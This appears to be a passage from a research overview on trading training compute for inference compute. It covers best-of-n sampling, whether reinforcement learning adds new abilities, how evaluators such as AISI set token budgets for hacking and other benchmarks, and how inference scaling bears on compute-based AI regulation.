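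Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times as much inference, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The figures he quotes in support imply a somewhat smaller increase. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. This is very close to Jones's figure for Hex, but probably by coincidence, since Jones measured computation and this ratio is in tokens. A token from a smaller model takes less computation, so the ratio in FLOPs should be lower.

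Both figures are rough averages. The models in the two groups differed in training compute, release date, training data and training methods, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these differences.

The two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because OpenAI released them together and trained them with similar methods. The larger one took almost ten times as many chip-hours to train. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives their scores at each effort setting. In the table, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and HealthBench grades answers in realistic health conversations.

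| Benchmark | 20b, low | 20b, high | 120b, low | 120b, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, no tools | 37.1% | 91.7% | 50.4% | 92.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 37.4% | 60.7% | 47.9% | 62.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, no tools | 56.8% | 71.5% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| MMLU | 80.4% | 85.3% | 85.9% | 90.0% |
| HealthBench | 40.4% | 42.5% | 53.0% | 57.6% |

On competition math, the smaller model at high effort scored far above the larger model at low effort and almost matched the larger model at high effort. On HealthBench, the smaller model gained only two points from high effort and still scored more than ten points below the larger model at low effort. OpenAI attributes the smaller model's weakness on knowledge-heavy tasks such as GPQA to its size. A long chain of thought can combine facts a model has learned, but it can't reliably supply missing ones. Snell and colleagues chose math because they expected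 extra inference to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge it needs.

The smaller model saves less computation per token than its name suggests, because both models are sparse. They use 3.6 and 5.1 billion parameters per token, so the smaller one can write only about 40% more tokens for the same number of FLOPs. It saves more in training and memory. It runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model needs a chip with 80.

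The value of extra tokens also depends on the task. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests tool use in customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. The larger model tended to gain more per token on harder benchmarks. Each estimate comes from only three effort settings per model, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

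### Do larger models need fewer tokens?

A larger model uses more compute per token, but it would offset some of that if it could solve the same problem in fewer steps. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) tested for this effect in five models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each task could be made harder by lengthening the input, up to 500 items.

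As the input got longer, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially toward a minimum level:

chance of success ≈ minimum + (starting level − minimum) × e^(−n/ν).

Here n is the length of the input, and ν measures how long an input the model can typically handle. For addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Over this range, ν grew in proportion to N^0.69, so doubling the number of parameters, N, let a model handle inputs about 1.6 times as long.

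However, the larger models' correct answers were not consistently shorter. When the task was to find an item in a list, estimated answer length barely changed with model size. Size had small effects on length in some other tasks, but in different directions. A larger model could solve longer problems, but it wrote about as much as a smaller one on problems that both could solve.

This result may be consistent with Ruiloba Portilla's finding that models with more training need fewer tokens, because the two studies measured different things. He measured the tokens needed to reach a given score on a whole benchmark, which a model can reduce by solving more of the problems. Laber and colleagues compared the length of correct answers to problems of the same size. Their models had also all learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which may have led them to produce reasoning of similar length. Laber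 and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not extend to other model families or less mechanical tasks.

### When the smaller model is cheaper

The two costs, training and inference, can be combined in an example. Suppose a developer can train a model with either 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOPs, and that

- both models are dense and follow the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which gives them 91 and 289 billion parameters;
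- the larger model writes 10,000 tokens per query, and the smaller one needs 14.4 times as many, or 144,000, for the same accuracy, as in the GPQA figures;
- generating a token costs 2N FLOPs, and other costs are negligible.

The smaller model then uses 2 × 91 billion × 144,000, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per query, and the larger one uses about 5.8 × 10¹⁵. The smaller model writes over 14 times as many tokens, but each takes less than a third as much computation, so a query takes only about 4.5 times as much. Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and each query uses about 2.04 × 10¹⁶ more, so the break-even point is about 440 million queries.

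| Queries | Total for smaller model (10²⁴ FLOPs) | Total for larger model (10²⁴ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.3 | 10.1 |
| 100 million | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| 440 million | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 16 |
| 10 billion | 263 | 68 |

A research group that needs a million answers would save almost 90% with the smaller model. A popular chatbot would pass the break-even point quickly. Epoch AI cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the larger model would generate the 4.4 trillion tokens needed for 440 million queries in 44 days.

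The break-even point is sensitive to the assumptions. With a token ratio of 25, the exchange rate Ruiloba Portilla states, it drops to about 225 million queries. If the queries are easy and both models need only a tenth as many tokens, it rises to 4.4 billion. If the smaller model can't reach the required accuracy however many tokens it uses, as on the hardest MATH problems, there is no break-even point.

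Long answers also need more computing resources than 2N per token accounts for, partly because the model has to reread stored data for every earlier token. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this data is disproportionately large for small models. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs 3.5 gigabytes of it, almost three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has more than 50 times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes.

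If we count only the arithmetic on the parameters, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter model. When Sadhukhan and colleagues also counted the work of reading and processing earlier tokens, the same budget covered only about 9,000 tokens from the smaller model. On AIME 2024, they found it best to use extra compute on a larger Qwen3 model up to about 14 billion parameters, and only then on longer reasoning or more attempts. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was about 7 billion.

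This threshold depends on the model's design and the hardware. Techniques that read only the most relevant earlier tokens made small models much more competitive in the same study. The estimates also assume a data center that serves many requests at once. On a personal device, reading the model's parameters can be the main demand on the hardware, which favors a small model.

A developer pays most of the smaller model's cost later, as people use it, which is an advantage because computation tends to get cheaper over time. A developer who isn't sure how many people will use a model also risks less money by training the smaller one.

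A developer can also choose a model of another size. Epoch AI shows that if increasing training compute by a factor of 10ᵇ reduces inference compute by a factor of 10ᵃ, total compute is lowest when training gets a share a/(a + b). In the break-even example, a tenfold increase in training (b = 1) reduces inference 4.5-fold (a ≈ 0.66), so training should get about 40% of the total. At 440 million queries, training gets 8% with the smaller model and 80% with the larger one. If the same trade-off holds between the two sizes, training a model with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and using it to answer the same queries would take a total of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, almost a third less than with either of the other models.

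## Extra inference in place of special training

More attempts can sometimes make up for a smaller model. They might also make up for a lack of special training, if a general model given many attempts can match one trained to reason or to do a particular task.

### Conventional models with many attempts

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) compared four conventional models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) with five reasoning models (o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking). The eight tasks were AIME, Omni-MATH (a larger set of olympiad math problems), GPQA Diamond, calendar planning, maze questions, questions about the relative positions of places on a map, Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, and the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through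 a set of points.

The models generally attempted each problem five times. The researchers then compared a reasoning model's single-attempt accuracy with the accuracy a conventional model would reach if a perfect verifier chose among its five answers. The table gives the results for four of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, best of five | Best conventional model, best of five | Best reasoning model, one attempt |
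|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 13.0% | 35.1% | 56.8% | 96.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1% | 74.2% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| Mazes | 45.1% | 68.3% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Maps | 66.4% | 78.2% | 87.7% | 83.8% |

The conventional models seem to have nearly caught up on every task except SAT, but the other three tasks are multiple-choice, so guessing can help. The small gap on GPQA is poor evidence that GPT-4o could work out the answers. Each GPQA question has four options, so five random guesses would include the right answer 76% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o's five attempts did.

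Balachandran and colleagues also found large gaps on AIME, Omni-MATH and the traveling salesman problem, where guessing helps much less. On a single attempt at AIME 2025, the conventional models scored between 3% and 27%, and the reasoning models between 45% and 78%. Conventional models could write at most 4,096 tokens per answer, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 65,536, so the comparison wasn't at equal numbers of tokens.

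The researchers then gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts at each problem on AIME 2025 and on two sets of 100 traveling salesman problems. Coverage on the easier set rose from 42% to 95%, almost matching o1. On AIME it rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, and on the harder traveling salesman set it barely improved. A user could get the full benefit on the easier set without knowing the answers, because software can measure all 256 routes and keep the shortest. On AIME, the researchers used the answer key as the perfect verifier.

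They also tried up to 32 successive attempts. After each wrong answer, the model saw the correct answer and wrote a criticism of its solution without revealing that answer. It then used the criticism to try again. For GPT-4o, this feedback worked better than separate attempts on the easier routes but worse on AIME, perhaps because the model had more trouble finding a flaw in a math solution than in a short route. The reasoning model o1 gained more from feedback than from separate attempts.

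All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones score far higher on AIME and GPQA. Nobody seems to have repeated the whole study with models from 2026. The closest recent experiment is in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), which compares two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B with the same architecture and size, one trained to reason at length and one not. It selects programs using public tests instead of a perfect verifier.

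Eight attempts by the non-reasoning version came within 0.2 points of the accuracy of one attempt by the reasoning version on MBPP+, a set of basic programming problems, and took less than half the time and energy. On HumanEval+, the single reasoning attempt was 1.3 points more accurate and took less time and energy. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the eight attempts were 1.3 points more accurate and took similar time and energy. So for programming tasks with tests, a few attempts without reasoning can replace long reasoning in a model of this size, though they don't always save time or energy.

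Among leading models, reasoning training has made a larger difference. Epoch AI found that the best score on its broad capability index has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for non-reasoning models. Some of that gap probably reflects where developers have invested.

### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

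If a conventional model can match a reasoning model when given enough attempts, reasoning training may only have raised the odds of answers the model could already find. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mostly does this. They tested models on math, programming and visual problems before and after such training. For math, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly starting from base models, which have learned only to continue text. The models got the same prompts before and after training and could write up to 16,384 tokens.

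The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and math problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model had about nine percentage points more coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while coverage at 256 attempts steadily fell.

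An invented benchmark with two equal groups of problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, first group | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of success, second group | 1% | 0.05% |
| Benchmark accuracy, one attempt | 5.5% | 40% |
| Coverage, 256 attempts | 96% | 56% |

A user with a perfect verifier and 256 attempts should choose the original model here, and almost everyone else should choose the trained one.

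Coverage on math problems can include lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. On GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of six, excluding one unclear case. They also found that the original model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but tested this on only two AIME problems.

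Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, thought that lucky guesses mattered much more. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version on ordinary coverage and on a stricter measure that also required correct reasoning. The original model caught up on ordinary coverage, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

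They explain this with the advantage formula used in training. If a share q of answers has sound reasoning, which leads to the right result with probability α, and flawed reasoning does so with probability β, then

average advantage of sound reasoning = (1 − q) × (α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β. With q = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound reasoning has an average advantage of about 1.0 and flawed reasoning −0.43, so training favors sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

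This result depends on an 8-billion-parameter model's judgments of the reasoning. Wen and colleagues had the model check each solution several times, and they read some of the hardest cases themselves, but the judge is also a reasoning model and might prefer the trained model's style. The trained model also showed little advantage on MATH-500 and none on Minerva.

Part of the disagreement comes from test conditions. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) finds that a base model's coverage at 256 attempts is close to the trained model's when both use a thinking format and can write up to 16,000 tokens. Without that format, training appears to add much more coverage than it does. With both models tested under the same conditions, training raised single-attempt accuracy by 7.2 points and made answers 25% shorter.

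A tight length limit can also hide what a model can do without special training. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), training lowered coverage at 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but raised it from 63.3% to 64.2% for one with 4 billion. The larger model exceeded the limit of about 4,000 tokens on 21.6% of its attempts before training and 1.2% afterward, so some of its coverage gain probably came from finishing within the limit.

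### Problems solved only after training

The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add new abilities comes from puzzles that models are very unlikely to have seen. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) bases its puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build machines that sort robots by the colors on their tapes. The researchers invented a programming language for these machines. In one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test problems, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below one in 4,000.

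Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because a model can't learn from a problem if every attempt fails. The researchers therefore first rewarded the share of test cases a program passed, which led the model to write an occasional correct program. They then rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of programs were correct. Accuracy then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved nearly all the test problems.

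The partial rewards gave the model information that a pass or fail doesn't, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that standard training often adds little coverage. But it does show that training can teach a model to solve problems it failed in all 128 attempts. The new skill also carried over to some other problems. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder cases and combinations of familiar ones, but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different approach.

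Adding easier problems to training can have the same effect as partial rewards. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that a model began solving a difficult path-finding task after the researchers mixed in easier versions. They suggest that it learned skills on the easy problems, such as exploring one branch and then backtracking, that made it more likely to solve the hard ones.

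Combining existing skills may explain many of these gains. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used the number puzzle Countdown and removed every training problem whose solution had the form A/B + C or built on it. The trained model still learned to use this form. The original model could write such expressions but rarely matched them to the right puzzles, even with 512 times the training budget.

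*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained one model on two separate skills, using remembered facts and using facts in the prompt, and another directly on tasks that combined them. Reinforcement learning gave the first model an advantage that remained at 512 attempts. It also gave the second an advantage, but the version without reinforcement learning caught up by 32 attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes that a model that fails to produce a complete solution may still learn to solve the problem through training, because it may already have the necessary parts.

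A model still needs some successes to learn from. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) finds that models learned a new action only after it had succeeded in enough groups, and that researchers could calculate the required number before training.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) produced those successes with a little outside help. They found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points across five models and three math benchmarks, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

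In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, coverage usually fell but rose on BoxNet, which supports parts of both positions. The large gains generally came on tasks where coverage had been low. The training data also mattered, since adding 5,000 programming problems to 48,000 math problems reversed the direction of the change on CodeContests. The claim that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities is therefore a fair description of many math experiments, but it doesn't hold in general.

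### How little of the text training has to change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a model's answers account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. The training had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write new answers, but used the trained model's choice whenever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. This changed about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

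Starting every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, alone raised accuracy to 13.2%, and the later replacements added another 5.2 points. A few tokens can have this much effect because every later token depends on them. The answers with replacements averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model and 6,504 for the trained one, so one effect of training was to make the model reason for longer.

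The mixed system also kept more of the base model's variety. It covered 67.5% of the problems at 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, it has to run both the base model and the trained one at every step, so it can't replace training.

Power sampling tries to get the benefits of further training from the base model alone. It makes likely answers more likely by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescaling the results. With a power of 4, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% would become 84% and 16%. There are too many possible answers to calculate this directly, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and accepts or rejects each change, which takes much more computation than writing one answer.

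*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) reports that power sampling matched reinforcement learning, and sometimes beat it, when each returned a single answer. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5%, while the trained model scored 84.4%. On AIME, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it gave no consistent improvement, and nearly twice as many responses ended without an answer.

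In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained models to imitate the sharpened probabilities directly, which avoided the sampling procedure's errors but produced inconsistent gains. They conclude that power sampling helps mainly by finding answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, so it can't help much when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

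### Training on the results of search

Extra inference and training also work well together. A developer can run a compute-intensive search on many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the model to produce them directly. Reinforcement learning repeats this process continually.

Suppose each attempt takes 5,000 tokens and succeeds 10% of the time, so a user with a reliable checker needs ten attempts on average. The developer generates 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, which takes 5 billion tokens, and trains the model on the correct ones. If this raises the success rate on new problems to 40%, users need 2.5 attempts on average and save 37,500 tokens per problem. After about 133,000 problems, users have saved as many tokens as the developer used to generate the attempts, not counting the compute used for training.

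*ARC Prize 2025* describes SOAR, a system that applies this idea to ARC puzzles. A language model searches for programs that solve the puzzles, and the system then trains the model on records of its search. The paper credits SOAR with improving open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52% without using human-written solutions.

A model can also learn from a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The distilled version's coverage was well above the original's at every number of attempts, which was not true of the models they trained with reinforcement learning. Distillation gives the smaller model methods that it might never have found by sampling.

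Both approaches need good examples. If a checker accepts wrong solutions, the model learns from those too. Training on a narrow set of successes can also reduce the variety that made the search productive.

### Small models for one task

Training for a single task can let a very small model compete with general ones. The Tiny Recursive Model, described in *ARC Prize 2025*, has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a guess at the output grid and a set of internal numbers that serve as working memory. In each of up to 16 rounds, it repeatedly updates the working memory and then uses it to revise the grid. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. The released version of OpenAI's o3 scored 53% and 2.9% at medium effort, although the two models may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

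CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and does all its learning at inference time. For each puzzle, it starts a new network from random values and spends about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card learning the shortest description of the puzzle it can find. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles this way.

These systems can't explain a solution, write a program or answer a question in words. Using the approach on another kind of problem would require suitable examples and probably a different design. Their advantage over general models on ARC was also brief, since cheap general models far outscored them by mid-2026.

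Larger models can also lose some generality through specialized training. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on math improved math scores for both a Qwen and a Gemma model, but on other tasks one model's score often rose while the other's fell. Training on 40,000 worked math solutions made Gemma worse on every task tested outside math. A developer who specializes a model therefore has to retest it on everything else it will be used for, whereas running extra attempts leaves the model unchanged.

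## What the trade-off implies for measuring and governing AI

Extra attempts and longer reasoning can raise a model's benchmark score without changing the model, so the score depends partly on how much the tester spent. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, argues that a score published without its budget on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, reflects the budget as much as the model. The omission matters most in safety tests, because a tester who stops at a small budget can miss results that a better-funded user would get.

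### How evaluators set token budgets

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and a similar benchmark. They allowed ten attempts per task, with limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens. They also reviewed the agents' records to see, among other things, how often the token limit had caused a failure.

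Until late 2025, larger token limits rarely changed such results, because models got stuck or lost track of their work long before they reached them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reports that this had changed. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, up to a limit of 50 million tokens, and newer models gained more than older ones. A run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change a decision about whether it is safe to release.

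AISI researchers then tested whether this holds outside hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks of programming, math, medicine and expert knowledge. They set limits on total input, output and reasoning tokens that were far above the usual ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, they allowed 5 million tokens per question, while published evaluations typically allow about 64,000. The software condensed the history when it passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved.

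Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench kept rising well past the usual budgets, though the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On HealthBench, every model's score leveled off within the usual budget.

The runs with feedback measure something close to coverage, since the model can keep guessing until it is told that it is right. A patient with a medical question gets no such feedback, but an attacker usually finds out whether an attack worked. High-budget scores with feedback are therefore more realistic for hacking than for most other uses.

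AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, gives the clearest example of a token budget changing a result. It uses the 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's hacking tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the best models' horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

The larger budget also made progress look faster. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller limit, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double it every 2.9 months.

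A fixed limit has this effect because long tasks take more tokens, so the limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's tests is an attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Evaluators also have reasons to keep a small token limit. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare new results with old ones. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. A large budget is informative only if the test includes some tasks that models still fail.

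AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports which tasks they can solve at each one, and how reliably. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as the budget grows. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) similarly recommends setting a reasonable minimum budget for Terminal-Bench, then testing whether the conclusions change above it. In its tests, most of the difference between two harnesses disappeared when the slower one had more time, so a single time limit would have made a difference in speed look like a difference in ability.

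AISI and Irregular also suggest calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Here is an invented example with 100 attempts at each budget.

| Average cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $50 |
| $4 | 20 | $20 |
| $15 | 25 | $60 |

The middle budget is the most economical, and testing there avoids paying for many hopeless attempts. But a well-funded attacker may be willing to pay $60 for a success, so a safety test that stops at the middle budget would understate the risk. The additional successes in the last row also cost much more than the row's average, because the extra $1,100 buys only five of them, at $220 each.

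Choosing a budget is even harder if models keep improving when they use more compute than they did in training. Tillman expects this to make testing for dangerous capabilities much more difficult.

### Longer tasks and more spending on the same task

Models now use far more tokens per task than they did in 2024, which might suggest that their progress comes from using more inference. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warns that if it does, each tenfold increase in inference could make AI work up to ten times as expensive. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than employing those people.

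*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that the rise in spending has two possible causes. A model may spend more on a task of the same size, or it may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. To separate the two, Redwood Research compares the cost of the AI with the cost of a person doing the same work.

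| | Human time | Human cost | AI cost | AI cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, longer task | 8 hours | $800 | $40 | 5% |
| New model, same task | 1 hour | $100 | $40 | 40% |

The new model costs eight times as much in both cases. If the $40 covers an eight-hour task, the next model could do a 64-hour task for $320, still 5% of what a person would cost. If the $40 covers only the one-hour task, another eightfold increase would bring the cost to $320 for work worth $100. The advantage over human labor shrinks only when the figure in the last column rises, and Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for that case.

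Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 came without a large rise in that share, contrary to Ord's concern. A likely exception is the advances behind the gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, some of which probably came from spending much more relative to human cost. This is an informed guess, and the post's charts use made-up data.

AISI found that, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any model used to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. This supports the idea that longer tasks simply take more work. However, these counts leave out failed attempts, which a user would also have to pay for.

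The time horizons suggest both causes. Raising the token limit 20-fold made the horizon 7 times as long, so the limit per hour of human work rose from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million tokens. In Redwood Research's terms, most of the larger budget went to longer tasks, but the cost relative to a person's almost tripled.

Even so, the cost was probably low. Fourteen hours of work at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour costs $470, and security experts earn more than the average. The most expensive run in AISI's March tests cost less than $60. The comparison is rough because those runs used older models than the ones with the 14-hour horizon.

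Tests at a fixed token budget give separate evidence that extra tokens don't account for all the progress. AISI gave models 10 million tokens per attempt on the simulated company network. GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%, which would have taken GPT-4o to only 2.7 steps.

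To settle the question, researchers would have to track the cost of AI relative to human work across many generations of models. METR (2026) describes such measures, which plot a score against spending for both agents and people and need a common unit, such as dollars. METR expects the agents' curves to flatten sooner than people's on most current tasks.

### Legal thresholds based on training compute

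Under several laws, a model's training compute determines whether it needs closer oversight. Regulators can estimate this compute before anyone has tested the model, and for years it was a good guide to capability.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, the developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs and a revenue test to decide which companies must meet transparency requirements. A Biden administration executive order also used 10²⁶ FLOPs but has since been rescinded. Britain relies on voluntary testing.

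*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, US and British rules it examined bases an obligation on the amount of inference. A developer can therefore make a system more capable after training, by increasing inference, without crossing any regulatory threshold.

European law doesn't rely only on its training-compute threshold, though. Ord points out that the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account. The AI Office can also designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if its training compute was below the threshold. By Ord's reading, SB 53 has no similar provision for judging models by capability.

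Even the training figures are hard to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that governments rely on company reports, and that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to verify them.

Training compute now tracks capability only loosely. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs per training run, and many used far less. These included models that advanced the frontier of capability.

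A rule that covered only single training runs above 10²⁶ would therefore have missed some of the world's best models. Better data and algorithms also let developers get more from the same training compute, so inference isn't necessarily the reason these models stayed below the threshold. We also can't tell from the statement whether a particular law covers them, because a law may count the compute from several stages of training together.

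### How inference could weaken the thresholds

Ord describes two ways in which inference could undermine these rules: by making deployed systems stronger, and by producing better training data.

Ord's example of a stronger deployed system is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs that uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The smaller model falls below every threshold mentioned above, while the larger one exceeds them all. The extra inference would be far too expensive to use on every request, but a user might pay for it on a few important tasks. Ord acknowledges that the gains from current methods often level off before inference is scaled up that far.

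Fernando Ruiloba Portilla argues in his August 2026 reply for MIRI that diminishing returns limit this danger. MIRI is a research institute that has proposed an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs, so it matters a great deal whether inference could make up for the lost training.

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord give similar estimates of how much inference it takes to replace a given amount of training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, so replacing three orders of magnitude of training would take about 16,000 times as much inference, close to Ord's 10,000. They differ on whether inference can replace that much training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, extra tokens eventually stopped helping, while more training helped at every token budget. He therefore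 concludes that the threat to the thresholds is weaker than Ord feared, but adds that regulators should still allow for a possible jump in capability.

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence is strongest for exam questions. His main benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, AIME, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long texts. His token counts are totals for a whole benchmark, so the 1.6 million tokens that the less-trained models needed on GPQA Diamond come to at most about 8,000 per question. AISI allowed thousands of times as many on a single hacking task, and saw no plateau on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling with a filter to choose among the results, which works best on tasks where results can be checked reliably.

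The argument from diminishing returns is therefore weakest for hacking, one of the abilities that most concern regulators. But AISI's results don't show that a model below the thresholds could match one above them. GPT-4o's poor result on the simulated network suggests that older models would need something besides more tokens.

Ord is also concerned that developers could train a model on the results of its own search and repeat the cycle, so that each new model produces better training data for the next. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

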